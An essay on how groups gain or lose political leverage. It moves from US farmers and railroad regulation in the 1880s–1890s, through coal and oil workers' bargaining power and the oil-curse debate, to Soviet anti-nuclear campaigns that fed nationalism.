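The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wabash* decision of October 1886 took away much of the power over railroad rates that *Munn* had left to the states. The Court ruled that a shipment from Gilman to New York was interstate commerce from start to finish, so Illinois could not regulate the rate even for the part of the journey inside Illinois. The state could still regulate rates on shipments within its borders, such as those from Cairo to Chicago. But much western grain went to other states or to Europe, and the legislatures that farmers could most easily influence could no longer regulate the through rates on it.

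Only Congress could fill the gap. Farmers had less influence there, and state legislatures, not voters, still chose senators, but Congress acted within four months. The Interstate Commerce Act of February 1887 required "reasonable and just" rates and made railroads publish them. It banned pools, in which competing companies agreed to share traffic or revenue, and forbade charging more for a shorter haul than for a longer one on the same line under similar conditions. It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission, to which any shipper could complain.

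This new channel for voice was weak because the Commission needed the courts to enforce its orders, and a railroad could drag out a case for years. Eichengreen and colleagues described how far scholars disagree about the Commission's effects. Robert Porter thought the ban on pools had hurt the railroads' cartel, Paul MacAvoy thought the cartel stayed strong until 1894, and Thomas Ulen doubted that the Commission was ever effective in its first ten years. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the Commission had no power to set rates and left the rule on short hauls with little force.

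In 1890 the Supreme Court further reduced state power by giving judges the final word on whether a state's railroad rates were reasonable. According to commentary from Oxford University Press (2013), people with lawyers could increasingly bypass the polls, the remedy Waite had recommended.

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (1965) that the railroads wanted federal regulation. Their pools kept collapsing because each member could gain by secretly undercutting the others. A national law might keep rates up where these private agreements had failed, and it would also protect the railroads from hostile state legislatures. If Kolko was right, the law of 1887 helped the railroads more than the farmers who opposed them.

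Edward Purcell replied in 1967 that railroad managers were divided, and that pressure for the law came from many groups, including merchants and independent oil producers, that felt threatened by the new national economy. The act is also hard to reconcile with Kolko's argument because it outlawed the pools that many railroad leaders wanted Congress to legalise. Albro Martin added in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that federal regulators later kept rates so low that railroads could not invest enough. Kolko's evidence better supports the narrower claim that many executives preferred one weak federal commission to numerous state ones.

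### The Farmers' Alliance and the Populists

During the 1880s farmers put more effort into finding alternatives to the businesses they depended on. The Farmers' Alliance, which began in Texas, set up cooperatives to sell crops and buy supplies. In 1888 a cartel raised the price of jute cloth, which was used to wrap cotton bales, by more than 60%. The southern Alliance organised a boycott and had cotton cloth ready as a substitute for the next harvest. Yet the jute cartel outlasted the Alliance, and most of the southern cooperatives had failed by the early 1890s.

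The Alliance also had to overcome the problem Olson described, that farmers could benefit from its lobbying without joining. According to Stewart's *The Economics of American Farm Unrest, 1865-1900*, the Dakota branch managed this because it offered members services that outsiders could not get, and its township chapters were small enough for neighbours to put pressure on anyone who stayed out. Goodwyn (1978), in *The Populist Moment*, complained that historians had attributed the rise of Populism to "hard times" and overlooked the cooperatives where farmers learned to organise.

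Alliance members helped found the People's Party, whose supporters became known as Populists. The party's July 1892 platform called for a graduated income tax and government ownership of the railroads, telegraphs and telephones. James Weaver, its presidential candidate, won 8.5% of the vote that November and 22 of the 444 votes in the Electoral College, which formally chooses the president.

Black farmers in the South had the least influence. Most white farm groups excluded them, and southern states were taking away black men's votes in the same years. In 1891 some black cotton pickers in Lee County, Arkansas, went on strike for higher pay, and a posse killed about fifteen people. Losing influence was not enough to make black southerners revolt, because white violence made revolt extremely dangerous.

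### The Pullman strike and the election of 1896

The next great railroad strike began in Pullman, a company town near Chicago where the Pullman Company built sleeping cars. After a financial panic in 1893, the company cut wages by about a quarter but did not lower the rents on its workers' houses. The workers went on strike in May 1894. The American Railway Union, led by Eugene Debs, then refused to handle trains with Pullman cars, and traffic stopped across much of the West.

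The strikers now had the national organisation they had lacked in 1877, but their leverage provoked a stronger response. The federal government obtained a court order against the boycott, and President Grover Cleveland sent troops to Chicago over the protests of the governor of Illinois. About 30 people died, and Debs went to prison. Government lawyers based their case partly on the Interstate Commerce Act and the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, laws that farmers had supported to restrain large companies.

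In 1896 the Populists joined the Democrats in backing William Jennings Bryan. He dropped the demand for public railroads and campaigned mainly for "free silver", the unlimited coinage of silver, which would raise prices and make debts easier to repay. Bryan won 46.7% of the vote and lost to the Republican William McKinley. Many industrial workers feared that inflation would reduce the value of their wages, and some employers warned them that their jobs depended on a McKinley victory.

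### Did railroad power cause the farmers' protest?

Freight rates fell throughout this period. The average charge for moving a ton one mile dropped from 2.18 cents in 1870 to 0.73 cents in 1900. But crop prices fell too, and if the price of wheat and the freight charge both halve, shipping still takes the same share of the crop's value. Robert Higgs therefore compared freight rates with farm prices in "Railroad Rates and the Populist Uprising" (1970). According to Stewart, Higgs found that the ratio varied a great deal between 1865 and 1900 and improved little for farmers until the 1890s.

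In 1980, Mark Aldrich used different data and found that freight rates fell relative to crop prices in the 1870s, then rose from 1881 to 1897. Both studies support farmers' claims in the 1880s that they were not benefiting from cheaper transport, but the findings differ for the 1890s. If Aldrich is right, freight costs help explain the Populists but not the Grange, which peaked in the 1870s, when relative rates were falling.

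Mayhew (1972), in *A Reappraisal of the Causes of Farm Protest in the United States*, argued that farmers were objecting to their new dependence on markets. A family that grew most of its own food could get through a year of low prices more easily than one that had borrowed money to plant wheat. Mayhew compared the farmers' complaints with evidence on freight rates, interest rates and credit, and found that the protests began while rates were falling and credit was easy to get. Earlier price swings had not provoked the same response. The argument explains the timing well, but commercial farming spread along with the railroads, so it is hard to separate dependence on markets from dependence on one company. The difference matters for a theory of lost influence because farmers could demand that a railroad change its rates but had no one to petition about the world price of wheat.

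Economic historians have doubted that farmers were getting poorer. In a 1995 survey, 52% of the economists in the Economic History Association rejected the claim that the midwestern protests were a reaction to farmers' worsening economic status, and 22% agreed.

Unstable incomes may have mattered more than low ones. McGuire (1981), in *Economic Causes of Late-Nineteenth Century Agrarian Unrest*, compared 14 northern states from 1866 to 1909 and found more unrest in those where farm prices, yields and incomes varied more. James Stock found a similar pattern for foreclosures, which could frighten many farmers who never lost their own land. These results favour a material explanation, although 14 states are too few to separate the effect of unstable incomes from that of other differences between the plains and elsewhere.

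The vote for Weaver in 1892 fits the complaint about transport better. Klein and colleagues compared counties within the same state and found that where shipping to New York cost twice as much, the Populist share of the vote was about 14 percentage points higher. For shipping to Chicago, the difference was about eight points. They used Hirschman's idea of exit to explain why eastern farmers protested less. Farmers near large cities could switch from grain to milk or vegetables, an option that frontier farmers lacked. But the study assumed the same rail rate per mile everywhere, so its costs reflect distance and access to transport rather than overcharging by a particular company.

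California allows a more direct comparison because some of its wheat farmers could ship by water as well as by rail. Michael Magliari found that Populism did badly in their districts. These farmers grew the same crop for the same distant markets as neighbours who depended on one railroad, which suggests that this dependence added to the anger.

Eichengreen and colleagues studied Bryan's vote in more than 2,000 counties in 1896, allowing for differences in religion, race, industry and past party support. Bryan did better where crop prices had fallen further, where mortgage rates were higher and where there were fewer miles of railroad per square mile, a rough sign of weak competition. In the average county, crop prices had fallen 22% since 1886. By the study's estimates, Bryan would have won if they had fallen nearly twice as much, or if mortgage rates had averaged about 10% instead of 8%.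 No change in railroad density would have been enough. This is good evidence that prices and debt mattered more than railroads in 1896, but it is weaker evidence about earlier protests because Bryan's campaign was mostly about silver.

None of this measures whether farmers could get their governments to respond to them. Jeffrey Ostler came closer to doing so by comparing Iowa with Kansas and Nebraska. In Iowa, Republicans and Democrats competed for farmers' votes, and in 1888 the state gave its railroad commission the power to set rates. Republicans dominated Kansas and Nebraska, and farmers there got much less from them. In 1892 Weaver won about 5% of the vote in Iowa, his home state, and more than 40% in neighbouring Nebraska. Iowa also had steadier rain and more varied farms, which must explain some of the difference. Still, the contrast suggests that farmers were less likely to support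 a new party if the old ones responded to them.

### Why the protest faded

Crop prices began to rise in 1896, and new gold supplies helped push them up over the following years by increasing the amount of money in circulation. Farmers eventually did so well that people called 1910–1914 the "golden age of agriculture" (Gardner 2006, *American Agriculture in the Twentieth Century*). By then the Populist Party had disappeared. It had lost its separate identity by allying with the Democrats, and southern states had taken the vote from many poor white farmers as well as from black ones.

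Effective federal regulation came too late to have ended the protest, since Congress did not let the Interstate Commerce Commission set maximum rates until 1906. Rising prices better explain why farmers calmed down, although the earlier state laws may have helped keep their anger within ordinary politics. Farmers never came close to overthrowing a government, and they had some reason to keep voting because elections had already brought them results.

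Some of their other demands succeeded after the party was gone. Constitutional amendments adopted in 1913 allowed a federal income tax and let voters elect senators directly. In 1910, 24 years after the *Wabash* decision, Congress had restored the rule against charging more for a shorter haul, as the railroad had done at Gilman.

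## Coal, oil and the bargaining power of workers

American railroad workers stopped the trains in 1877 and again in 1894, and lost both times. Coal miners in Europe often did better. In *Carbon democracy*, the political theorist Timothy Mitchell (2009) argued that miners' control of the energy supply helped ordinary people win the vote and the welfare state, and that the later switch from coal to oil took away much of this power. He expanded the argument into a book of the same name in 2011. If Mitchell is right, people can lose influence when their country switches fuels, even if its laws stay the same.

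### Why a coal strike could stop a country

Before coal, people got their energy from woods, pastures, wind and streams, and no group of workers could cut off so many sources at once. Coal came from a few districts, such as South Wales and the Ruhr, and travelled along a few railways to the ports, factories and power stations that burned it. Mitchell compared this network to a tree, with many branches at each end and a single trunk between them. Miners, railwaymen or dockers who stopped work along the trunk could shut down industries far away.

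Miners were also unusually ready to strike. In the United States between 1881 and 1905, they went on strike about three times as often as the average worker in a major industry. They usually worked a section of the seam in pairs, decided where to cut, and rarely saw a supervisor. Many strikes began when owners threatened this independence with machines, longer hours or lower pay.

Workers had wanted better lives long before this, but they had lacked "an effective way of forcing the powerful to listen", Mitchell wrote in a passage from the book reproduced in *Democracy and fossil fuels* (2017). Miners' strikes in 1889 pushed the German Kaiser into supporting labour reforms. In 1918 Mackenzie King, whom the Rockefeller family had hired after a massacre of strikers at its Colorado mines, warned that stopping the mines and railways would paralyse a nation "more effectively than any blockade in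 time of war". King later became prime minister of Canada and began its welfare state. Mitchell claims that employers and politicians accepted universal suffrage and welfare partly to calm a labour movement that could do this much damage.

### The British strikes, 1912–1926

In 1912 nearly all of Britain's coal miners, about a million people, went on strike for a minimum wage. Within a month, Parliament passed a law that set up boards to fix minimum rates in each district, but it left out the figures the miners had demanded. Their union then formed a "triple alliance" with the railway and transport workers so that all three could strike together. In 1919 the miners won higher pay and a seven-hour day by threatening another strike, but the government refused to nationalise the mines.

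The alliance failed its first serious test. The mine owners locked out the miners in April 1921 to force them to accept wage cuts, and the railway and transport leaders called off their supporting strike hours before it was due to start. In July 1925 the owners announced new cuts, and this time the other unions promised to stop moving coal. The government gave way and subsidised miners' wages for nine months.

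While it subsidised the coal industry, the British government prepared for a strike by building up coal stocks, organising road haulage and recruiting volunteers to drive lorries and trains. When the subsidy ended, the owners locked the miners out again, and on 4 May 1926 more than 1.5 million other workers stopped work in support. Food and power supplies continued, and the union leaders called off the general strike after nine days without winning any guarantee for the miners. The miners held out until the autumn while Britain imported coal, and most then went back to longer hours and lower wages.

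The miners' leverage depended on how long the country could do without them, and a government with stocks, lorries and foreign coal could wait. Yet their defeat did not lead to revolt. The general strike was a mass protest with little violence, strikes became much rarer in the years after it, and union membership fell. This was partly resignation, but workers could still vote, and in 1929 Labour won more seats than any other party.

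### What oil changed

Underground pressure pushes oil to the surface, so an oilfield needs fewer workers than coal mines that supply the same energy, and they work above ground, where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines replace many of the railwaymen, and ships that burn oil need no stokers. About 15% of the world's coal crossed a border in the twentieth century, compared with 60 to 80% of the world's oil from the 1920s onwards. Tankers often left port without a final destination. If workers went on strike in one country, the company could send a tanker from another country.

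Mitchell also argued that governments chose oil partly for this reason. When Winston Churchill took charge of the British navy in 1911, its best coal came from South Wales, where miners were striking. Energy Transition's *McJihad* (2017), which summarises part of the book, quotes Churchill's remark that the general strike was "a factor which must be dealt with". After the Second World War, American planners sent scarce steel to build a pipeline from Saudi Arabia to the Mediterranean. They justified this partly as a way to weaken Europe's coal miners.

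European governments had strong reasons to switch to oil even without the strikes. Oil gives more heat per ton than coal, so warships that burned it were faster, and they could also refuel at sea. Admiral John Fisher had been urging the navy to adopt it for years before the Welsh strikes. Western Europe was short of coal after 1945, and Middle Eastern oil was cheap. The strikes probably strengthened the case for switching.

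Oil workers also resisted losing their leverage. In 1948 Iraqi strikers shut down the K3 pumping station, where the pipelines to the Mediterranean divided, and posted guards so that no petrol could leave. The company surrounded the site with machine guns and cut off the food. After two weeks the strikers set out to march 250 kilometres to Baghdad, and the police trapped them on the way. Oil workers in Saudi Arabia held a general strike in 1956 and demanded a constitution and the right to form unions and parties. The American-owned oil company named their leaders to the security forces, which jailed or deported them.

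These examples, all from Mitchell's own article, suggest that force caused much of the loss of workers' bargaining power that he attributes to pipelines and tankers. In Iran in late 1978, strikes cut oil output from nearly six million barrels a day to about a quarter of that within weeks. The Shah's soldiers could occupy the oilfields but not run them, and the strikes helped bring him down.

### Did coal bring democracy?

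The dates weaken the claim about votes. Britain gave the vote to many urban working men in 1867 and to many miners and farm labourers in 1884, decades before the triple alliance. The largest extension came in 1918, when Parliament could hardly deny a vote to men who had fought in the war. Mitchell's argument fits the minimum wage of 1912 and the shorter hours of 1919 better than the extensions of the vote.

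Coal also powered dictatorships. Victor Seow's *Carbon Technocracy* (2022), discussed in a Toynbee Prize Foundation forum (2024), follows a huge mine at Fushun in Manchuria under Japanese and then Chinese rule. Its managers fingerprinted workers to keep track of them, and neither government let the workers turn their role in producing coal into political power. Coal gave workers leverage only where they could organise and the state would not shoot or replace them. Turnbull (2021), in *Energy, history, and the humanities*, argued more broadly against the view that energy determines history. Mitchell had denied holding that view, and wrote that outcomes depended on the alliances people built around a fuel.

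Later British strikes support this more modest version. Miners struck in early 1974, just after the price of oil had quadrupled, and the government put much of industry on a three-day week. The prime minister, Edward Heath, called an early election on who governed Britain and lost office. When the miners struck again ten years later, Margaret Thatcher's government had large coal stocks and power stations that could burn more oil, and the miners lost after a year on strike.

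### Why elites give way

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) offered a more general explanation. They argued that elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave poorer people the vote mainly because they feared revolution. In their model, a rich elite sets taxes, and the poor majority's only influence is the threat of revolt. The elite receives a share θ of all income. A revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys a share μ of the economy and gives the poor the rest.

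Suppose the economy produces 100 a year, of which the elite takes 60 and the poor get 40. If a revolt would destroy 40% of the economy and leave the poor with the rest, they would have 60. They would gain 20 by revolting, so the elite has to offer them something. If a revolt would destroy 70%, the poor would have only 30, which is less than they have now. The threat of revolt disappears and the elite can stop making concessions, although it still takes 60% of the income. In general, if the elite takes a share θ of income and a revolt would destroy a share μ of the economy, the poor have 1 − θ now and would have 1 − μ after a revolt, so they gain from revolt only if θ is greater than μ.

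The model can also explain why an elite would give up power when it could hand out money instead. People can organise a revolt only in some years, perhaps during a war or a slump, and the elite has no reason to keep paying once the danger passes. Suppose that taxing the rich could give the poor another 25 a year, and that revolt would again destroy 40%. Suppose also that the threat of revolt returns in one year out of five, and that people value each year at 90% of the year before. If the elite pays only when threatened, its offer is worth as much to the poor as a steady income of 47, which is less than the 60 they would get by revolting. The vote would let them collect the 25 every year, raising their income to 65 and removing their reason to revolt.

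Strong unions change this calculation. If workers can threaten the elite in nine years out of ten, the elite's promise is worth about 63, which is enough to keep the peace without giving workers the vote. Imperial Germany was similar. It had a powerful workers' movement, and in the 1880s its government, which did not answer to parliament, introduced sickness, accident and old-age insurance.

An elite can also use force. Acemoglu (2026) explains in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* that greater inequality gives the poor more reason to revolt, but also gives the rich more to lose from democracy and so more reason to pay for repression. Democracy is therefore most likely at moderate levels of inequality. Other economists have argued that elites widened the vote because they were divided among themselves or wanted a better-educated workforce. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested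 whether the threat of revolution led to wider voting rights in Europe between 1820 and 1938. They used upheavals in neighbouring countries as a sign of danger, and found that governments extended the vote further when the threat was greater.

The model leaves out the kind of power the miners had. A strike costs the elite income without permanently destroying the economy, so workers can have leverage even if a revolution would ruin them. A government that no longer needs their work is safe from strikes as well, and can spend the savings on soldiers.

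### States that live on oil

A rentier state funds itself with income from a resource rather than by taxing its people's work. The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its modern meaning in a 1970 study of Iran. Hazem Beblawi later added that only a few people in such a state produce the income, while the rest spend or distribute it. Some forecasts about AI are based on a comparison with these states.

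Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, ran the first careful statistical test of whether oil makes states less democratic. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, he compared each country's score on a ten-point democracy index with its fuel exports five years earlier, measured as a share of national income. He controlled for income, religion, past democracy and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. An increase of one standard deviation in oil reliance lowered the score by about half a point. Countries as dependent as Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports equalled about 45% of national income, lost 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops, which employ far more people, had no such effect.

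Ross then looked for the reasons. Governments that relied more on taxing incomes, profits and sales were more democratic, and including taxes in the analysis reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Military spending accounted for about 6% of the effect. Most of the effect remained unexplained. The political scientist John Waterbury doubted the link between taxes and democracy in the Middle East, where heavy taxation had led to revolts but not to demands for representation.

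Ross reports a more serious difficulty in a footnote: the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with its own past. This method, called fixed effects, removes lasting differences such as a country's colonial history, which could have produced both its oil industry and its dictatorship.

### The dispute over the oil curse

"Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, challenges the idea of a resource curse by tracking countries over time, with data going back to 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, democracy tended to decline as resource income rose in only eight. It tended to increase in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Across 163 countries, an extra $1,000 of oil income per person was associated with a democracy score 0.055 points higher the next year on a 100-point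 scale, which is close to zero and not the decline a resource curse would imply.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reproduced this result exactly but argued that it mixed two different periods. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments seized their assets in the 1970s. By one estimate, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. They also objected that following only resource-rich countries cannot show what would have happened to them without oil, which is the same mistake as studying only revolts.

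Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate, about 1.7% a year. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 3.7% for countries without oil and 1.6% for those with it. At these rates, 53% of autocracies without oil would become democracies over twenty years, compared with 27% of those with oil. For countries with more than $500 of oil per person, the yearly rate was 0.7%.

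The size of the effect is less certain. With fixed effects, a typical rise in oil income lowered the democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years if the change began after 1980, but by 4.7 points if it began after 1984. Andersen and Ross thought nationalisation was the cause but said they could not prove it. Still, the gap in transition rates is large, and Haber and Menaldo's average over two centuries could easily hide it.

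In "Oil Wealth and Regime Survival in the Developing World" (2004), Benjamin Smith compared 107 developing countries from 1960 to 1999 and found that regimes with more oil wealth lasted longer, even after allowing for repression. They also faced fewer protests and civil wars. When oil prices crashed in the 1980s, protests increased in the states most dependent on oil, but their regimes were no more likely to fall.

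Smith later doubted such findings. In *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, Smith and Waldner (2021) argued that oil helped determine which states exist. Small Gulf monarchies with oil and British protection became independent, while similar places without them were absorbed by larger neighbours. When the analysis corrects for this, oil no longer appears to help autocracies survive. The objection also matters for Andersen and Ross, because five of the eleven countries that produced more than $500 of oil per person in 1970 were small Gulf monarchies. The safest conclusion is that oil money helped some autocrats resist democracy after the 1970s, but it remains unclear how far it did so outside the Gulf.

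### Why some oil states are calm and others violent

Some studies of civil war found the opposite of Smith's early results. James Fearon and David Laitin (2003) found that the odds of a civil war starting were about twice as high in countries that earned more than a third of their export income from fuel. Yu-Hsiang Lei and Guy Michaels (2014) studied discoveries of giant oilfields, whose timing depends partly on luck. A discovery raised the chance of internal armed conflict by five to eight percentage points within four to eight years, from a baseline of about 10%. But Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui (2013) found no clear effect of oil wealth on conflict when they compared each country with its own past.

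In 2009, Matthias Basedau and Jann Lay suggested a way to reconcile these results. They found more conflict in countries that depended heavily on oil, but less in those with a lot of oil per person. Two million barrels a day at $70 each bring in about $51 billion a year before costs, which would be about $255 for each of 200 million Nigerians or $34,000 for each of Kuwait's roughly 1.5 million citizens. Kuwait's rulers can afford to give almost every citizen a reason to leave them in power, while Nigeria's can afford to do so for only some.

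The people of the Niger Delta, where most of Nigeria's oil comes from, lived with oil spills and received little of the money. In 1995 the military government hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other activists from the Ogoni, one of the Delta's peoples. From 2006, armed groups blew up pipelines and kidnapped oil workers, at times cutting the country's oil output by about a quarter. In 2009 the government offered an amnesty with monthly payments, and more than 20,000 people signed up. Oil had given the Delta's people little power to strike, but they could still sabotage its production and transport. Palestinian rebels had also used sabotage in the 1930s, repeatedly blowing up the pipeline from Iraq to Haifa.

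The Delta's grievances were about pollution and money as well as lost influence, so the conflict cannot show which mattered most. But Kuwait is hard to explain if lost influence alone leads to revolt. Its rulers need little of their citizens' work or taxes, and they have faced no revolution. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, they gave each citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and free basic food for more than a year. Saudi Arabia promised about $130 billion in new spending. Bahrain, which had less oil money, had a mass uprising, and its rulers put it down with help from Saudi troops. Libya had plenty of oil and still fell into civil war, although its ruler might have won had there been no foreign air strikes.

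Rulers who don't need their people can therefore be both less accountable and more secure, as in the model when the cost of revolt rises to 70%. They stay secure as long as they can pay enough people and rely on their soldiers. Revolt becomes more likely where the money reaches only some groups, or where the groups left out can still cut it off.

### Norway

When Norway found its first large oilfield in 1969, voters could already dismiss the government that would receive the oil revenue. The country's constitution dates from 1814, governments had needed the elected parliament's support since 1884, and all adults could vote by 1913. Unions and employers had agreed on national rules for settling disputes in 1935.

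Norway's parliament taxed oil companies' profits heavily and in 1990 set up a fund to invest the surplus abroad. Since 2001 governments have aimed to spend only the fund's expected return, now estimated at 3% a year. The fund has grown to about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. Norwegians still pay high taxes on their incomes and purchases, so the state still depends on their work. According to Ross, fuel exports equalled about 13% of Norway's national income in the mid-1990s, slightly more than in Iran in 1983. Reliance on oil alone therefore cannot explain why Norway was a democracy and Iran was not.

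Norwegian oil workers also kept considerable leverage. In July 2022 a strike by offshore managers threatened to cut the country's gas exports by more than half when Europe badly needed them. The government stopped the strike on its first day and sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration. This took away the strikers' strongest means of pressure, though they still had their union and the right to vote.

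Norway was already fairly rich in 1969, so its institutions may not deserve all the credit, and early democracy did not guarantee the same result elsewhere. Venezuela had been a democracy for only fifteen years when the oil boom of 1973 began. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that oil revenue arguably paid for decades of democracy there. But Venezuelan governments spent heavily and borrowed more. After oil prices fell in the 1980s, a rise in petrol prices and bus fares set off riots in 1989, and the security forces killed hundreds of people.

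## Nuclear power and the break-up of the Soviet Union

Nuclear power did more than oil to bring Soviet citizens onto the streets, although oil earned the country much of its foreign currency. From 1987, people in several republics campaigned against reactors that ministries in Moscow had built or planned near them, and many of the campaigners went on to demand independence. The Soviet state broke up at the end of 1991, an outcome that striking miners and angry farmers had not come close to producing. Comparing what people did about the reactors before and after independence helps to show whether they had objected to the radiation or to having no say in how the reactors were built and run.

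### How Moscow chose the sites

Soviet planners built their nuclear industry in secret, at first to make bombs. *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago*, a history of the industry, describes how they closed off much of Estonia's northern coast around a uranium works. They treated the Kazakh steppe as empty land and carried out about 450 nuclear tests there.

Power stations were less secret, but local people had hardly any more say over them. Ministries in Moscow appointed the managers, ran the reactors and decided where to build them, often close to the cities that would use the electricity. Metsamor in Armenia is about 30 kilometres from the capital, Yerevan, in a region prone to earthquakes. Ignalina in Lithuania produced more electricity than the republic needed, and most of the workers who moved there to run it were Russian speakers.

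Residents who objected had few options before 1986. Elections offered a single candidate, the police broke up independent organisations, and moving to another city required a permit. People could still write to officials or newspapers. Shortly before the Chernobyl accident, a Ukrainian literary weekly published an article by a resident of Pripyat, the town where the plant's workers lived. It described shortages of skilled labour, poor materials and an unrealistic schedule at the fifth reactor, then under construction, but no official had to respond. The CIA's *The Chernobyl' Accident* (1987), a secret paper that the agency later released, cites the article as one of several warnings about the plant.

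### What Chernobyl revealed

When Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, officials from Moscow reached the site within hours. The government told the public nothing until foreign countries demanded an explanation, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the Communist Party for a year, did not speak about the accident until 14 May. In August, Soviet scientists presented a detailed report to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. The report circulated widely in the West, but the government never released it to Soviet citizens, even those who lived beside a reactor of the same design at Ignalina.

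Many people outside Russia saw the disaster as something Moscow had done to them. According to the CIA, nearly all of the 135,000 evacuees and more than 20,000 recovery workers were non-Russians, and people in the Baltic republics regarded the call-up of reservists for the clean-up as ethnic discrimination. People demonstrated against the Ignalina and Leningrad plants as early as June 1986. About 60 members of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences signed a petition against finishing Chernobyl's fifth and sixth reactors, and Moscow shelved the plan, possibly because of their arguments.

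In December 1987 the CIA saw no sign that public resentment would force a change in Soviet nuclear policy, but warned that Chernobyl might give discontented citizens something to organise around. Officials began to shut down the nuclear plant in Armenia in February 1989.

### The campaigns against the reactors

The campaigns grew under glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of allowing more open discussion, which began in late 1986. Pollution was a fairly safe subject because the Politburo, the Party's top committee, did not regard environmentalism as political (Aris, Jegelevicius and Nuttall, *Death of the Soviet Union*, 2021). Speakers could therefore demand that Moscow stop building reactors in Lithuania before they could demand that it leave.

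The political scientist Jane Dawson followed these campaigns until 1995, observing local groups and reading activists' private papers. Dawson's *Eco-nationalism* (1996) argued that opposition to nuclear power was mainly a substitute for nationalism and a way to demand more local control. The opposition took different forms depending on how strong and united national feeling was in each place.

In Lithuania the anti-nuclear and national causes quickly merged. In September 1988 thousands of people formed a human ring around the Ignalina nuclear plant, with the support of Sąjūdis, a movement that had started that June. Work on a third reactor stopped. EVN Report notes that Zigmas Vaišvila, who led the fight against the plant, later won a seat in the Soviet congress. According to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Nationalities in the USSR*, the Baltic popular fronts began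 as some of Gorbachev's strongest supporters, but by 1988 they were demanding much more than he offered.

In Armenia, a few thousand people marched through Yerevan in October 1987 against a chemical plant and the Metsamor nuclear reactors. A smaller crowd marched the next day over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mostly Armenian region inside Azerbaijan, and within months that dispute had drawn far larger crowds. *How nuclear power saved Armenia*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, explains that after the lies about Chernobyl, few Armenians trusted official assurances that Metsamor was safe. An earthquake in December 1988 killed at least 25,000 people. Metsamor was 75 kilometres from the epicentre and kept running undamaged, but the authorities shut its two reactors in February and March 1989.

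Ukraine had more reactors and a less united national movement, with support for independence strongest in the west. Campaigners still stopped planned stations at Chyhyryn and in Crimea, and in August 1990 the republic's parliament banned the construction of new reactors.

### What happened after independence

Opposition to nuclear power then faded in all three countries. Ukraine lifted its ban in 1993 and later finished several reactors. Lithuania kept Ignalina running and relied on it for most of its electricity. When the European Union made closing the plant a condition of membership, many Lithuanians objected. Baltic Worlds' *The country of mountains of black ash* (2008) reported that most of those who voted in an October 2008 referendum wanted to keep it open. Turnout was just under half, too low for the result to count, and the last reactor closed at the end of 2009.

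Armenia's reversal was even more striking. Its government decided in 1993 to restart one of the Metsamor reactors, and the reactor produced power again in November 1995. Down To Earth (1995) described Armenians cheering the reopening of a plant that thousands had marched to close. In 2023 officials announced that the reactor could run until 2036, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Armenia* (2023).

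Apart from some reinforcement, the Metsamor reactor was the same in 1995 as in 1989, and it was still in an earthquake zone. But Armenians now had their own government to decide whether to run it. This fits Dawson's argument that control had mattered more than radiation. The Lithuanian vote of 2008 also fits, since voters who had once opposed a plant that Moscow imposed now defended it against an order from Brussels.

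A shortage of electricity also gave Armenians a simpler reason to change their minds. Metsamor had supplied 40% of the republic's electricity before it closed, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Azerbaijan then blockaded Armenia during the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and for several winters many households had only an hour or two of electricity a day. The Jamestown Foundation (1995) attributed the change in public opinion to this energy crisis. Independence and the blockade came so close together that it is impossible to tell from Armenia alone which mattered more.

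The campaigns may also have faded because they had succeeded. Moscow closed Metsamor while Armenia was still a Soviet republic. Some leaders entered parliament, and during the economic collapse of the early 1990s many other people were too busy earning a living to campaign.

Russia is a useful comparison because Moscow kept control of the nuclear plants there. Babcock (1997) traced a campaign between 1987 and 1991 against a plant near Rostov, in southern Russia, where most protesters were Russians and were not under foreign rule. Street protests also shrank in Russia after 1991, which suggests that independence was not the only reason they shrank elsewhere. But when the Kostroma region held a referendum on a planned plant in 1996, 87% of voters rejected it.

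Kazakhstan is harder to explain with Dawson's theory. A mass movement there stopped nuclear testing in 1989, but few Kazakhs wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and Kazakhstan was the last republic to declare independence. People who had lived downwind of hundreds of explosions had good reason to fear radiation itself. Lithuanians also still had some doubts about nuclear power after independence. In a 2012 referendum, more than 60% of voters opposed building a new nuclear plant. Dawson's evidence is strongest for Lithuania and Armenia before 1991, where opposing a reactor was a safer way to oppose Moscow.

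### From ecology to nationalism

In *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* (2002), the political scientist Mark Beissinger used press reports to count protests across the Soviet Union. He counted 185 demonstrations and 50 episodes of mass violence from 1965 to 1986, and 6,663 demonstrations and 2,177 episodes of mass violence from 1987 to 1992 (totals from Förster 2013, *Bordercrossing books*). Demonstrations rose from an average of about eight a year to more than 1,100. Part of the increase may reflect newspapers' greater freedom to report protests, but censorship could hardly have hidden crowds as large as those that gathered after 1987.

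Ecologists were among the first to test the new limits, along with hippies, Crimean Tatars and Baltic dissidents. All of these groups had held small demonstrations by the spring of 1987. The first huge protests came in February 1988, when up to a million people in Yerevan demanded that Nagorno-Karabakh join Armenia. By the summer of 1989, nationalist crowds of hundreds of thousands had become fairly common in the Baltic republics and the Caucasus.

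In *Nationalism and the Collapse of Soviet Communism*, Beissinger (2009) found that protests with nationalist but not democratic demands were almost three times as frequent as those with democratic but not nationalist demands, and drew ten times as many participants. The gap between protests with nationalist demands and those with economic demands was even wider, although living standards were falling sharply.

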